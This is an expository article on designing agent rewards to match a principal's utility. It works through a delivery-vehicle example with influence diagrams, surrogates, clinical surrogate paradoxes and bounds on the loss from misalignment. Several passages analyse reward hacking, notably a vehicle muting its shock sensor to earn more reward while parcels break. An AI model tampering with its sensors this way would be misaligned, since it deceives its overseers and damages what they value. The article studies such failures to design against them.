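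Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the second rule, which requires a complete ranking. They argue that rationality doesn't demand one and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid being exploited. The analyst's reply shows that people must choose, but a forced choice may be arbitrary, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a trade-off the person endorses. The mistake matters more when an agent makes the decision, because an agent that maximises a reward acts on the numbers directly, whereas Keeney regards them as a source of insight for people, who then decide for themselves.

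A range of values is sometimes precise enough to choose a route. Suppose the delivery principal can say only that a late, intact parcel is worth between 50 and 65 points. Throughout that range, the motorway is better in light traffic and the back road is better in heavy traffic. The best route in heavy traffic changes only when a late parcel is worth more than about 66.1 points. If the principal's range were 50 to 70, it would not settle which route is best in heavy traffic. A vehicle with a single number for its reward would choose a route without detecting this, while a vehicle that used the whole range could detect it and ask the principal.

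## When a reward covers everything the principal cares about

The delivery principal wants the parcel to arrive on time and intact. The vehicle can check the time, but it can't see inside a sealed parcel, so its reward can't depend directly on the parcel's condition. *User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) addresses problems of this kind, in which the principal and agent have different values and no common way of describing the decision. Such problems are especially likely when the principal is a person and the agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things.

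The principal-agent problem in economics usually involves only a difference in values between the principal and the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the example of a company that sets wages so that an employee will act in its interest. A human courier may not care about broken parcels but knows what a broken parcel is, so the company can deduct the damage from the courier's pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) presents a theory of delegation to AI systems that likewise gives the principal and the agent different utility functions over the same set of outcomes.

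Different descriptions can also mislead a machine trying to learn what a person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses grid puzzles in which a person heads for one of two goals. Someone who ignores certain notches in the grid may have no way to reach the more valuable goal and settle for the less valuable one. A machine that assumes the person took the notches into account will wrongly conclude that they prefer the less valuable goal.

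### Both views in one diagram

An influence diagram of Shapiro and Shachter's problem needs four groups of nodes:

- O, what the agent observes before it chooses
- D, the agent's decision
- X, the attributes on which the agent's reward depends
- Y, the attributes on which the principal's utility depends

The diagram also needs two value nodes, Reward with parents X and Utility with parents Y. Reward belongs to the agent and Utility to the principal, so they are not added together, and the agent chooses its policy by Reward alone. X and Y can overlap. For example, Arrival can belong to both because the vehicle can measure the time as well as the recipient can.

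Structural alignment is the condition that the agent's choices can affect the principal's utility only through attributes on which the agent's reward depends. Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe it as a conditional independence relation. With the four groups above, the relation is

P(Y | X, D, O) = P(Y | X)

which means that Y is irrelevant to D and O given X. Somebody who already knows X learns nothing more about the principal's attributes from hearing what the agent saw or did. The graphical test is whether X d-separates Y from D and O. An attribute that belongs to both X and Y passes automatically, so only the rest of Y needs checking.

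The condition includes the agent's observations because they may contain information about Y that the reward ignores. If the vehicle observed that a parcel contained glass, a reward that treated all parcels alike would give it no incentive to carry that parcel more gently.

The word "structural" has another meaning in recent writing on AI governance. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses it for the question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

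### A reward for punctuality alone

Suppose the designer rewards the vehicle only for punctuality, so X contains only Arrival. If the vehicle can't see the traffic, its chance of being on time is 0.7 on the motorway and 0.95 on the back road, so it takes the back road. The principal's expected utility is then 68.6 instead of 87.12, a loss of 18.52.

The graph shows the problem without this arithmetic. The arc Route → Condition connects the decision to one of the principal's attributes, bypassing Arrival, so knowing Arrival can't block that path.

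A traffic report doesn't help, because the vehicle takes the back road whether traffic is light or heavy. The back road's 0.95 is higher than the motorway's 0.9 in light traffic and 0.1 in heavy traffic. The back road is the right choice in heavy traffic, but in light traffic it lowers the principal's utility by 95.04 − 68.6 = 26.44. The average loss, compared with the best use of the report, is 19.83.

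Shapiro and Gervasio describe a driving simulation in which leaving something out of the reward had visible effects. A car learned to drive among several hundred others on a three-lane loop, under four different reward functions. One version, the "goldfish driver", carried an imaginary fishbowl and lost reward whenever it sped up, slowed down or changed lanes. It learned to follow the car in front more closely than the other versions did, because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on slower cars. The "safe driver", whose reward depended only on the time to a possible collision, strayed furthest from its target speed. The experiment didn't measure any passenger's preferences, so it can't show how much a passenger would lose, but the goldfish driver would have poorly served one who wanted both a smooth ride and a safe following distance.

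An agent can still choose well without structural alignment if the numbers happen to be favourable. Suppose roadworks cut the chance of arriving on time by the back road from 0.95 to 0.6. The punctuality reward then sends the vehicle along the motorway, which is also best for the principal. But the graph hasn't changed, and the vehicle will return to the back road as soon as the roadworks end. Structural alignment is useful because it doesn't depend on such coincidences.

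### Adding a shock sensor

The designer can give the vehicle a surrogate for the parcel's condition, meaning something the vehicle can sense that stands in for an attribute the principal cares about. Suppose a shock sensor reads high with probability 0.02 on the motorway and 0.6 on the back road. After a low reading the parcel is certainly intact, and after a high one it is intact with probability 0.5. These numbers give the same chances of an intact parcel as before:

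- Motorway: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99
- Back road: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

In the new diagram, the chain Route → Reading → Condition replaces the direct arc from Route to Condition. Reading represents both the jolts, which can cause breakage, and the sensor's record of them. One node is enough for both as long as the sensor records the jolts accurately.

If the reward depends on Arrival and Reading, the design passes the test. Every trail from Route or Traffic to Condition now goes through Reading, which blocks it. Given a high reading, the parcel has an even chance of being intact, whichever road it took.

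A reward of one point for a punctual arrival and one for a low reading is then enough. The expected reward is 0.7 + 0.98 = 1.68 points on the motorway and 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35 on the back road, so the vehicle takes the motorway. If the vehicle can see the traffic, the expected reward on the motorway is 1.88 points in light traffic and 1.08 in heavy traffic, so it correctly switches to the back road when traffic is heavy.

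Real sensors make mistakes, and even rare mistakes violate the condition. Suppose the sensor gives a low reading for one strong jolt in twenty. After a low reading, the parcel is intact with probability 0.9995 if it came by motorway but only about 0.965 if it came by the back road, so the route still provides information about whether the parcel is intact. The simple reward still favours the motorway, which scores about 1.68 points to the back road's 1.38. The graphical test can show that some influence bypasses the sensor, but not how much it matters.

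### Muting the sensor

Now suppose the vehicle gains a third option, which is to take the back road with the sensor muted. A muted sensor always reads low. If the vehicle can't see the traffic, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of a low reading | Chance of arriving intact | Principal's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 87.12 |
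| Back road | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.6 |
| Back road, sensor muted | 0.95 | 1 | 0.7 | 68.6 |

The simple reward gives the muted trip 1.95 points, more than either other option. The muted trip has the best chance of both a punctual arrival and a low reading, so any reward that favours punctuality and low readings, whatever points it assigns, will lead the vehicle to mute the sensor. The principal again loses 18.52.

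Jolts and readings now need separate nodes in the graph, because the vehicle can change one without changing the other. Jolts has arcs to both Condition and Reading, and Route has arcs to both Jolts and Reading. The trail Route → Jolts → Condition is open because the reward doesn't depend directly on Jolts. A low reading guarantees an intact parcel if the sensor was on, but there is a 30% chance of breakage if it was muted. A learning agent that tampers with its own sensors creates the same kind of open trail.

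The condition must therefore hold for every option the agent has, including those the designer never expected it to use. If an option breaks the condition, the designer can remove it. Shapiro and Gervasio describe a simulated car whose program lists the permitted actions in each situation, and the reward affects only the choice among them. A "reckless driver" that earned reward for near misses still couldn't ram the car in front, because the program made it brake.

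Removing the mute switch leaves the delivery principal no worse off. Removing the back road would also solve the problem, but the vehicle could then no longer avoid heavy traffic. When a traffic report is available, this would lower the principal's best attainable expected utility from 88.43 to 87.12.

### The same condition in clinical trials

A medical trial can take many years to show whether a treatment prolongs life, so researchers often measure a surrogate that can be observed earlier, such as whether a tumour shrinks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The fourth one listed in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* is that the final outcome should be conditionally independent of the treatment given the surrogate. This has the same form as structural alignment, with the treatment as D, the surrogate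 as X and the final outcome as Y.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites a serious failure, in which heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from heart disease. Statisticians call such a case a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

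A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule this out. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients with no detectable cancer left at surgery had 0.44 times the other patients' risk of relapse or death at any given time. But across trials, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable cancer explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death, with a confidence interval reaching 25%.

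The first figure compares patients and the second compares treatments. An agent's designer needs the second kind of evidence. Delivery records might show that parcels with low readings usually arrive intact, but the designer also needs to know whether a choice that lowers the reading makes the parcel safer.

Some surrogates pass this harder test. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, effects on survival without disease explained about 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. But a good surrogate can become worse as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, effects on survival without tumour growth explained 98% of that variation in ten older trials, when patients whose first treatment failed had few alternatives, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of new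 treatments weakening a surrogate, and warn that a drug with a new mechanism, which is comparable to the vehicle's third option, can do the same.

A designer has some advantages over a medical researcher, such as being able to add sensors and remove options. But a trial compares a few treatments that doctors chose in advance, whereas an agent searches all its options for the one with the highest reward. If an option improves the surrogate without improving the outcome, a capable agent is likely to find it.

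### When a surrogate and an outcome share a cause

A surrogate can fail even if the agent's choice affects the outcome only through it. Suppose the vehicle must choose between two country roads and doesn't know what it is carrying. Half of the parcels contain light glassware and half contain heavy books. The first road has loose gravel, which strongly jolts 40% of the glassware parcels and none of the books. The second has potholes, which strongly jolt 60% of the books and none of the glassware. A strong jolt always breaks glass and never harms a book. The sensor works perfectly.

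The gravel road produces high readings on 20% of trips and breaks 20% of parcels. The potholed road produces high readings on 30% of trips and breaks nothing. A vehicle that minimizes high readings takes the gravel road, which is the wrong choice.

Here, Reading has arcs from both Road and Contents, and Contents also has an arc to Condition. This design does not satisfy the formula. Reading is head-to-head on the trail Road → Reading ← Contents → Condition, so knowing the reading opens the trail. After a high reading, the parcel is certainly broken if it came by gravel and certainly intact if it came over potholes. The design does seem to satisfy the phrase "only through attributes on which the reward depends" if the phrase is interpreted causally, because the road can harm the parcel only by jolting it.

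*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes the same path in studies of job training. Researchers may want to predict trainees' long-term earnings from their early employment, but a trainee's ability can affect both. Once early employment is known, the training becomes informative about ability, and therefore about later earnings. The paper also describes a simpler failure, in which the training affects later earnings directly, like the arc from Route to Condition when the vehicle's reward covers only punctuality.

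*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that including more short-term outcomes as surrogates makes it easier to defend the assumption that no effect on the long-term outcome bypasses them. But the surrogates may still share a hidden cause with the long-term outcome. In that case, a change to a service could raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

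The delivery designer could let the vehicle scan a label that identifies the contents, and could make the reward depend on Contents as well as Reading. Contents then blocks the trail, and the reward can penalise jolts to glassware without penalising jolts to books. Researchers can't always measure the hidden cause, so Hung and Chen use indirect evidence about it, such as test scores from before a training programme. Their estimates for Job Corps, a US training programme, are close to experimental results in cases where the standard surrogate method is biased.

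### Effects missing from the diagram

A finding of structural alignment applies to the real world only if the diagram is accurate, because the test uses only the nodes and arcs that someone chose to draw. If the vehicle gained a mute switch and the designer kept a single node for jolts and readings, the designer would still find that the reward covered everything.

An adequate causal graph must include, among other things, all the effects shared by any two quantities in it. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, calls this requirement value sufficiency. For example, someone may think the value of drinking orange juice doesn't depend on the medicine they take. If they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect, they should add the side effect to the graph and revise their utilities. Vassend regards value sufficiency as a tentative assumption behind all decision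 making, which new causal knowledge can overturn.

The delivery diagram could have a gap of this kind. Suppose the back road runs through a village, and the vehicle wakes the residents if it passes at night. Noise is a shared effect of the route and the departure time. If neither the principal nor the designer thinks of noise, Y will contain only Arrival and Condition, and a reward based on punctuality and the shock sensor will pass the test even though the vehicle could wake the village without losing reward.

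Such omissions are likely, since people often overlook objectives that matter to them. Drawing the diagram also requires two kinds of knowledge, and one person may not have both. The principal knows what matters but may not know what the sensors measure or how the vehicle can affect those sensors. The designer may know the machine well but may never have met the people in the village.

### The right attributes with the wrong weights

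An agent whose reward covers everything the principal cares about may still choose badly. If the reward's attributes, X, include all the attributes in the principal's utility, Y, structural alignment holds whatever else X contains and however the reward weighs those extra attributes. For example, a reward equal to the principal's utility plus a large bonus for taking the motorway is structurally aligned, but an agent maximising it would keep the vehicle on the motorway even in heavy traffic.

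The condition is also easy to satisfy in principle. Shapiro and Gervasio point out that X can consist of everything the agent observes and does. Somebody must then assess a reward for a very large number of situations, though good surrogates reduce that work.

Even with a good surrogate, the designer has to choose the weights. Suppose a punctual arrival earns the vehicle 100 points and a low reading on the shock sensor earns 1. If the vehicle has no mute option and can't see the traffic, it expects 95.4 points from the back road and 70.98 from the motorway, so it takes the back road, as it did before it had the sensor. It will choose the motorway only if a low reading is worth more than about 43 points. If it can see the traffic, any value between about 9 and 146 points makes it choose the right road in both light and heavy traffic.

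## Setting the reward so that the agent chooses as the principal would

The designer doesn't have to guess how many points a low shock reading should earn. If structural alignment holds, so that the agent can affect the principal's utility only through attributes in the reward, a formula gives the answer. The reward for each situation the agent can perceive should equal the principal's expected utility in that situation:

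R(x) = E[U(Y) | x] = Σ_y P(y | x) · U(y)

Here x is a combination of values for the reward's attributes, and y is a combination of values for the principal's attributes. Shapiro and Gervasio call the result functional alignment, which means that the option with the highest expected reward is always the one the principal prefers.

### Why the best options coincide

Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering option d. Three steps show that its expected reward equals the principal's expected utility:

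1. Insert the formula for the reward: E[R | d, o] = Σ_x P(x | d, o) · Σ_y P(y | x) · U(y).
2. Replace P(y | x) with P(y | x, d, o). Structural alignment allows this, because it means that d and o are irrelevant to y given x.
3. Multiply P(x | d, o) by P(y | x, d, o) to get the joint probability of x and y, then add up over x. This leaves Σ_y P(y | d, o) · U(y), which is E[U | d, o].

Only the replacement in step 2 depends on how the designer built the agent. The rest is ordinary probability theory, although it assumes that the agent and the principal assign the same probabilities.

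The agent's expected reward equals the principal's expected utility for every option and every observation, so the same options are best for both. Functional alignment does not require this equality, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, would leave the agent's choices unchanged.

### The delivery vehicle's rewards

In the delivery problem, the vehicle can perceive whether it is on time and whether the shock sensor reads low or high. Combining the chance of an intact parcel after each reading with the principal's utilities (100 for a punctual, intact parcel, 60 for a late, intact one and 0 for a broken one) gives these rewards:

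| What the vehicle perceives | Chance of an intact parcel | Reward | Probability by motorway | Probability by back road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, low reading | 1 | 100 | 0.686 | 0.38 |
| Late, low reading | 1 | 60 | 0.294 | 0.02 |
| On time, high reading | 0.5 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.57 |
| Late, high reading | 0.5 | 30 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The probabilities are for a vehicle that can't see the traffic. Its expected rewards are:

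- Motorway: 0.686 × 100 + 0.294 × 60 + 0.014 × 50 + 0.006 × 30 = 87.12
- Back road: 0.38 × 100 + 0.02 × 60 + 0.57 × 50 + 0.03 × 30 = 68.6

These are the principal's expected utilities for the two roads, although the vehicle never learns whether a parcel is broken. If the vehicle can see the traffic, its expected reward on the motorway is 95.04 in light traffic and 63.36 in heavy traffic, which again matches the principal's figures. A traffic report is therefore worth 1.31 points to both the vehicle and the principal.

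Because the rewards are on the principal's scale, the designer can also subtract other losses from them. If the principal considers a motorway toll as bad as losing 3 points of utility, the vehicle should lose 3 points of reward for paying it. With the simpler reward of one point for punctuality and one for a low reading, the designer would have no obvious way to decide how much to deduct.

A reward can rank the four situations correctly and still lead the vehicle to choose the wrong road. Suppose the designer gives a late delivery with a low reading 90 points instead of 60 and leaves the other rewards alone. The order is the same, but in heavy traffic the motorway now has an expected reward of 89.82 and the back road 69.2. The vehicle stays on the motorway, and the principal loses 5.24.

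### What goes wrong when the vehicle can mute its sensor

Suppose the vehicle can take the back road with the sensor muted, which always produces a low reading. The table then gives that trip an expected reward of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98, but the principal's expected utility is still 68.6. Step 2 of the derivation fails because a low reading no longer means the same thing for every option.

Collecting more data may not correct the mistake. Suppose the vehicle mutes the sensor on every trip, and the designer recalculates the rewards from the records of those trips. Only 70% of the parcels with low readings are intact, so the rewards for low readings fall to 70 and 42. The muted trip now has an expected reward of 68.6, which matches the principal's average utility from the trips the vehicle makes. But most motorway trips also produce low readings, so the new rewards are too low for the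 motorway trips the vehicle should be making. The motorway's expected reward falls to about 61.2, and the vehicle goes on muting the sensor.

A better correction is to record the muting and make it an attribute of the reward. The vehicle then earns 70 points for a muted trip if it is punctual and 42 if it is late, while the original four rewards apply whenever the sensor is on. A muted trip has an expected reward of 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 42 = 68.6, and the vehicle chooses the motorway.

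This works because the vehicle can mute the sensor only on the back road. If it could also do so on the motorway, the parcel would have a 99% chance of being intact after a muted trip on one road and a 70% chance on the other, so the reward would have to depend on the road as well.

### Why alignment is always possible, and what it costs

Adding enough attributes always works. Shapiro and Shachter prove constructively that the conditions for trusting an agent can be established. In Shapiro and Gervasio's account, the central idea is to let x be the full set of the agent's observations o and actions d. Learning o and d then adds nothing to x, so structural alignment holds. The designer sets R(o, d) = E[U | o, d] for every combination of o and d.

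For a vehicle that sees the traffic and chooses between two roads, the reward needs only four numbers: 95.04 and 63.36 for the motorway in light and heavy traffic, and 68.6 for the back road in either case. But to supply them, the designer has to work out in advance what will happen on each road. The vehicle then only has to look up the larger number, so the designer has in effect made the decision for it.

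The number of assessments grows quickly. Suppose the vehicle can distinguish five levels of traffic, three kinds of weather, 24 hours of the day and ten classes of parcel weight, and has four roads to choose from. The designer would need 5 × 3 × 24 × 10 × 4 = 14,400 assessments. If punctuality and the shock reading still capture everything that matters to the principal, four rewards are enough.

Good surrogates also let the vehicle learn for itself which roads produce high readings, in which weather and at what times. The designer still has to find out how often a parcel with a high reading is broken.

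### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the principal's utility, and that the designer knows this before deploying the agent to learn from its environment. They call this the "be all you can be" guarantee.

The designer can know this in advance because the formula for R(x) doesn't include P(x | d, o), the probabilities of what each option will lead to. If a new road opens, the vehicle can learn how rough it is, and the rewards stay the same as long as a high reading still means an even chance of breakage.

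The agent's observations and options limit what it can do. Even a perfectly aligned vehicle can't avoid heavy traffic it can't detect, so a principal who could see the traffic might do better by choosing the road themselves. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that an agent's values are only one consideration in deciding whether to delegate to it.

The guarantee also applies to the policy that maximises expected reward, which a learning agent may take a long time to find. A vehicle that learns by trial and error will have to take some parcels down the back road to discover that the road is rough, and some of them will break. Training may not produce a system that maximises its reward at all.

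### Programming by reward in Icarus

Shapiro and his colleagues developed these ideas while working on Icarus, the programming language behind their simulated cars. An Icarus agent learns from experience which of its permitted actions earns the most reward. When a slower car is ahead, for example, the driving program lets the agent keep its speed, slow down or change lanes, but not speed up. Shapiro and Gervasio's "separation hypothesis" is that a designer can specify permitted actions and preferences separately.

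In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) tested this by giving one driving program four different rewards in the simulation that produced the goldfish driver. The car could speed up or slow down by two miles per hour, hold its speed, change lanes in either direction or brake in an emergency.

| Driver | Reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Lower the further the car is from its target speed | Followed other cars almost as closely as the goldfish driver |
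| Safe | Higher the longer the time to a possible collision, in front or behind | Kept the largest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Lower for any change of speed or lane | Kept the shortest following distance and cut off the fewest faster cars |
| Reckless | Higher for near misses, and lower the further the car is from its target speed | Sought out near misses |

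In a separate experiment, reported in *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*, Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) kept the reward the same and changed the program. They compared the structured driving program with a flat one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The flat program had more than 20,000 state-action pairs (combinations of a situation and an action available in it), compared with 24 in the structured program.

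The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but eventually earn less, because its program ruled out many policies. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 steps of learning. The flat agent could in principle have found a policy at least as good, but it had so many possibilities to search that it didn't find one in a reasonable time.

Neither experiment tests the alignment theorem. The designers wrote the rewards by hand and didn't measure any passenger's utility, so they had no principal's preferences to compare with the agent's choices. The four drivers show that changing only the reward can produce recognisably different behaviour, which is useful evidence for programming by reward. But the behaviour wasn't always easy to predict from the reward. For instance, the goldfish driver's reward doesn't include following distance.

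The comparison of programs is relevant to the guarantee because two agents with the same reward performed differently. With perfect alignment, a passenger would have known that the flat agent was trying to learn the right thing, but not whether it would learn it in time. Removing options by hand made learning much easier but risked removing the best policy too.

### Turning the theorem into a design method

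In 2004 Shapiro presented alignment as a practical method for building and then using agents. He argued that people hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because they seem risky, and that the underlying problem is communication. Engineers usually look for the problem in the agent's skills instead. An agent with a better representation of its user's interests would make fewer choices with unintended effects.

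Shapiro and Gervasio had described the two main steps a year earlier. The designer first gives the agent surrogates for some of the things the user cares about. The designer then runs experiments in which the agent and the user assess the same situation at the same time. The agent perceives it as x and the user as y, and the designer sets the reward for x to the user's expected utility for y.

For the delivery vehicle, the designer would compare shock readings with what recipients found when they opened their parcels. Ideally, the designer would find that half the parcels with high readings are intact, but any estimate between about 41% and 96% gives rewards that send the vehicle along the right road in both light and heavy traffic. An estimate from a random sample of 120 parcels with high readings would fall in that range more than 95% of the time.

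The designer may have to repeat the experiments later. James Gunderson and Cheryl Martin, who chaired the symposium where Shapiro presented the method, point out in the preface to its AAAI volume that when autonomous systems operate for long periods, equipment degrades and people's needs and preferences change. If the shock sensor became less sensitive with age, more parcels with low readings would be broken. If the recipient began to need parcels urgently, a late one might be worth 20 points instead of 60. In either case, the old rewards would no longer match the principal's expected utility.

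### Can people supply the numbers?

The method requires the principal's expected utility for each situation the agent perceives, and people may not be able to state it reliably. A recipient asked to rate "on time, high reading" has to consider how bad a broken parcel would be and how likely the parcel is to be broken. If the recipient wrongly believes that 90% of parcels with high readings break, the rewards for high readings will be 10 and 6 instead of 50 and 30. The vehicle will then stay on the motorway in heavy traffic, when it should take the back road.

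A decision analyst would reply that the two judgments should be separated. The recipient can assign utilities to parcels that arrive on time, late or broken, and the probabilities can come from delivery records.

This is harder when an outcome also depends on what the agent does next. A passenger may dislike being in the overtaking lane with a driver they think is clumsy but not mind it with a skilful one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that beliefs about an agent's ability play a key part in the preferences people express when they train AI systems by comparing examples of behaviour. If so, passengers' ratings of situations mid-journey will reflect both their values and their opinion of the car's driving.

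*The Pointers Problem* raises the deeper difficulty that people's utilities depend on latent variables, quantities in their own picture of the world that they infer but don't observe directly. The owner of an antique violin may care whether the journey has weakened the wood, even if no inspection could reveal it. Delivery records can't show how often that happens after a high reading, so the designer has to rely on someone's theory of how jolts affect old violins. If the owner and the designer think about the wood in different terms, it may even be unclear which quantity in the designer's model corresponds to the owner's concern.

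Designers who write rewards by intuition run into these problems too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight simple checks to the rewards in published research on self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. Koev (2026), in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, still describes writing rewards by hand as a serious bottleneck for autonomous driving, especially where a car has to balance safety, efficiency and social etiquette. This evidence supports Shapiro's case for a systematic method, but also suggests experts may struggle to choose good surrogates.

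Small errors in the reward can do only limited harm. Suppose the reward for every situation is within ε points of the principal's true expected utility there, whatever the agent has observed and done. Then the expected reward of each option is also within ε points of its expected utility. The agent could overrate one option by ε and underrate another by ε, so the option it chooses can be at most 2ε worse for the principal than the best one. In the delivery problem, the two roads are closest in heavy traffic, where they differ by 5.24 points, so errors of up to 2.6 points in each of the four rewards can't change the vehicle's choice.

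The muted sensor shows how this protection can fail. On a punctual muted trip, the original reward is 100 and the true expected utility is 70, so the reward is 30 points too high. An agent with many options is likely to find large errors like this, for much the same reason that the highest bidder for an oil lease has probably overestimated its value.

### Learning from corrections

Shapiro and Gervasio proposed another way to get the numbers: letting a passenger correct the car. The passenger would say "Slow down!" or "Go around that guy!" when they disagreed with its choice, and the car would obey if its program permitted the action. It would then adjust its estimates to give the passenger's choice a higher value in that situation.

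Their model was INCA, an assistant for planning the response to spills and other incidents involving hazardous materials. INCA suggests several schedules and the user picks one to develop further. It scores schedules with a weighted sum of their attributes and uses a variant of the perceptron algorithm to adjust the weights after each choice. In the basic form of this algorithm, the new weights are

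w + η · (f(preferred option) − f(agent's option))

where f lists an option's attributes and η determines the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the delivery vehicle starts with a weight of 100 on punctuality and 1 on a low reading, so it wrongly takes the back road when it can't see the traffic. Each time, the recipient corrects it by telling it to take the motorway. Compared with the back road, the motorway lowers the chance of being on time by 0.25 and raises the chance of a low reading by 0.58. With η = 10, each correction lowers the weight on punctuality by 2.5 and raises the weight on a low reading by 5.8. After seven corrections, the weights are 82.5 and 41.6, and the vehicle chooses the motorway without being told. With these weights, it would also choose correctly if it could see the traffic.

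The recipient has to know which road is better, though they never have to name a number. A recipient who doesn't realise that the back road breaks parcels would have no reason to object. The method also fits a weighted sum to the user's choices, so it assumes that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same assumption in most current methods for training AI systems on human preferences.

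Shapiro and Gervasio planned to test the proposal by counting corrections as the car gained experience and by giving passengers a questionnaire. They predicted that corrections would steadily decrease until the car had learned the best policy its program allowed. More adjustable weights would reduce the remaining corrections but slow the learning. This experiment would have come closer to testing alignment than the four drivers did, because it would have compared an agent's choices with a person's.

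### Rewards that add up over time

The delivery vehicle makes one choice and receives one reward. An Icarus agent acts repeatedly, and the quantity it tries to maximise is the expected value of

R(x₁) + γ · R(x₂) + γ² · R(x₃) + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To apply the alignment result at each step separately, the designer has to assume that the principal's utility for the whole sequence is also a sum over time, with the same discount factor.

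Many principals wouldn't discount so steeply. If a car chooses an action every second and γ is 0.99, a reward 100 seconds away counts for 37% of its value, and one at the end of an hour's drive counts for practically nothing. The designer can choose a discount factor closer to 1, such as γ = 0.9999, so that a reward an hour away still counts for about 70% of its value.

A sum over time also can't represent a principal who cares about how outcomes combine. Suppose the vehicle has to deliver two parts of a machine, and the delivery is worth 100 if both arrive intact and nothing otherwise. If the vehicle carries the parts together, both survive with probability 0.8 and both break with probability 0.2. If it carries them on separate days, each survives independently with probability 0.85.

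A designer might give the vehicle 50 points for each intact part. Ignoring the discount, the vehicle's expected reward is 80 points for carrying the parts together and 85 for carrying them separately, so it makes two trips. But the chance that both parts survive separate trips is 0.85², so the principal's expected utility is 72.25 for two trips and 80 for one.

The designer can solve this problem by making the reward depend on the past. The vehicle could earn nothing for delivering the first part and 100 points for delivering the second if both are intact. More generally, the designer can let x be the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and give a single reward at the end equal to the principal's expected utility given that history. The existence argument then applies to any utility function, but the number of assessments can become enormous. With four possible situations after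 each delivery, twenty deliveries have 4²⁰ possible histories, more than a trillion.

A short summary of the past is often enough, and for the machine, the vehicle needs to record only whether the first part survived. But postponing the reward can slow learning, because an agent that receives one number at the end has to work out which of its earlier choices led to it. Shapiro and Gervasio expected corrections to help here, since a passenger who says "Slow down!" identifies the wrong choice.

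## Delegating to an agent that differs in values, beliefs or interests

An agent is exactly aligned only if its reward includes the right attributes and assigns them the right numbers, and the agent shares the principal's probabilities. Principals will rarely find such an agent, but they can still work out how much utility they might lose by delegating to a misaligned one and whether it would do better than they could alone.

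### A bound on the loss

Small errors in a reward can cost the principal at most twice the size of the largest error. Similar reasoning covers an agent that also optimises imperfectly. Suppose that for every option, the agent's expected reward (ER) is within e points of the principal's expected utility (EU), and that the agent may choose an option up to h points short of the highest expected reward. If it chooses a and the best option for the principal is b, the loss has three parts:

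EU(b) − EU(a) = [EU(b) − ER(b)] + [ER(b) − ER(a)] + [ER(a) − EU(a)]

The first and last brackets are each at most e and the middle one is at most h, so the loss is at most 2e + h, or 2e if the agent optimises perfectly.

The bound also covers mistaken beliefs, as long as ER uses the agent's probabilities and EU uses the principal's. Suppose the delivery vehicle has the correct reward and can't see the traffic, but overestimates the chance that it is heavy. The true chance is 0.25, and the vehicle will wrongly take the back road only if its estimate is above about 0.83. At that threshold, it undervalues the motorway by 18.52 points, the same amount the principal loses if it takes the back road.

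An agent may know things that the principal doesn't, and this can make up for some misalignment. For a principal who can't see the traffic, a perfectly aligned vehicle that can see it is worth 1.31 points, so the bound guarantees that delegation is worthwhile if 2e is less than 1.31. The principal can tolerate much larger errors in this example, because a vehicle that misjudges heavy traffic only stays on the motorway, where the principal would have sent it anyway. To take the back road in light traffic, it would have to make errors of at least 26.44 points in total, so the principal can't lose by delegating unless e is at least 13.22.

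### Ranking agents

Shapiro and Shachter end their paper with distinctions that let a principal rank agents by the expected quality of their behaviour. A direct way to compare delivery vehicles is to calculate the principal's expected utility under the policy each one would follow:

| Reward | Sees the traffic? | Policy | Principal's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Yes | Back road only in heavy traffic | 88.43 |
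| Aligned, plus 3 points for the motorway | Yes | Back road only in heavy traffic | 88.43 |
| Aligned, plus 20 points for the motorway | Yes | Always the motorway | 87.12 |
| Aligned | No | Always the motorway | 87.12 |
| Punctuality only | Yes | Always the back road | 68.6 |

The vehicle with the 3-point bonus is slightly misaligned, but it serves the principal better than a perfectly aligned vehicle that can't see the traffic.

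Even the best available agent may not be good enough to delegate to. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that using every available safety measure doesn't by itself justify accepting the risk that remains. That risk must be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it.

### When a reward leaves out an attribute

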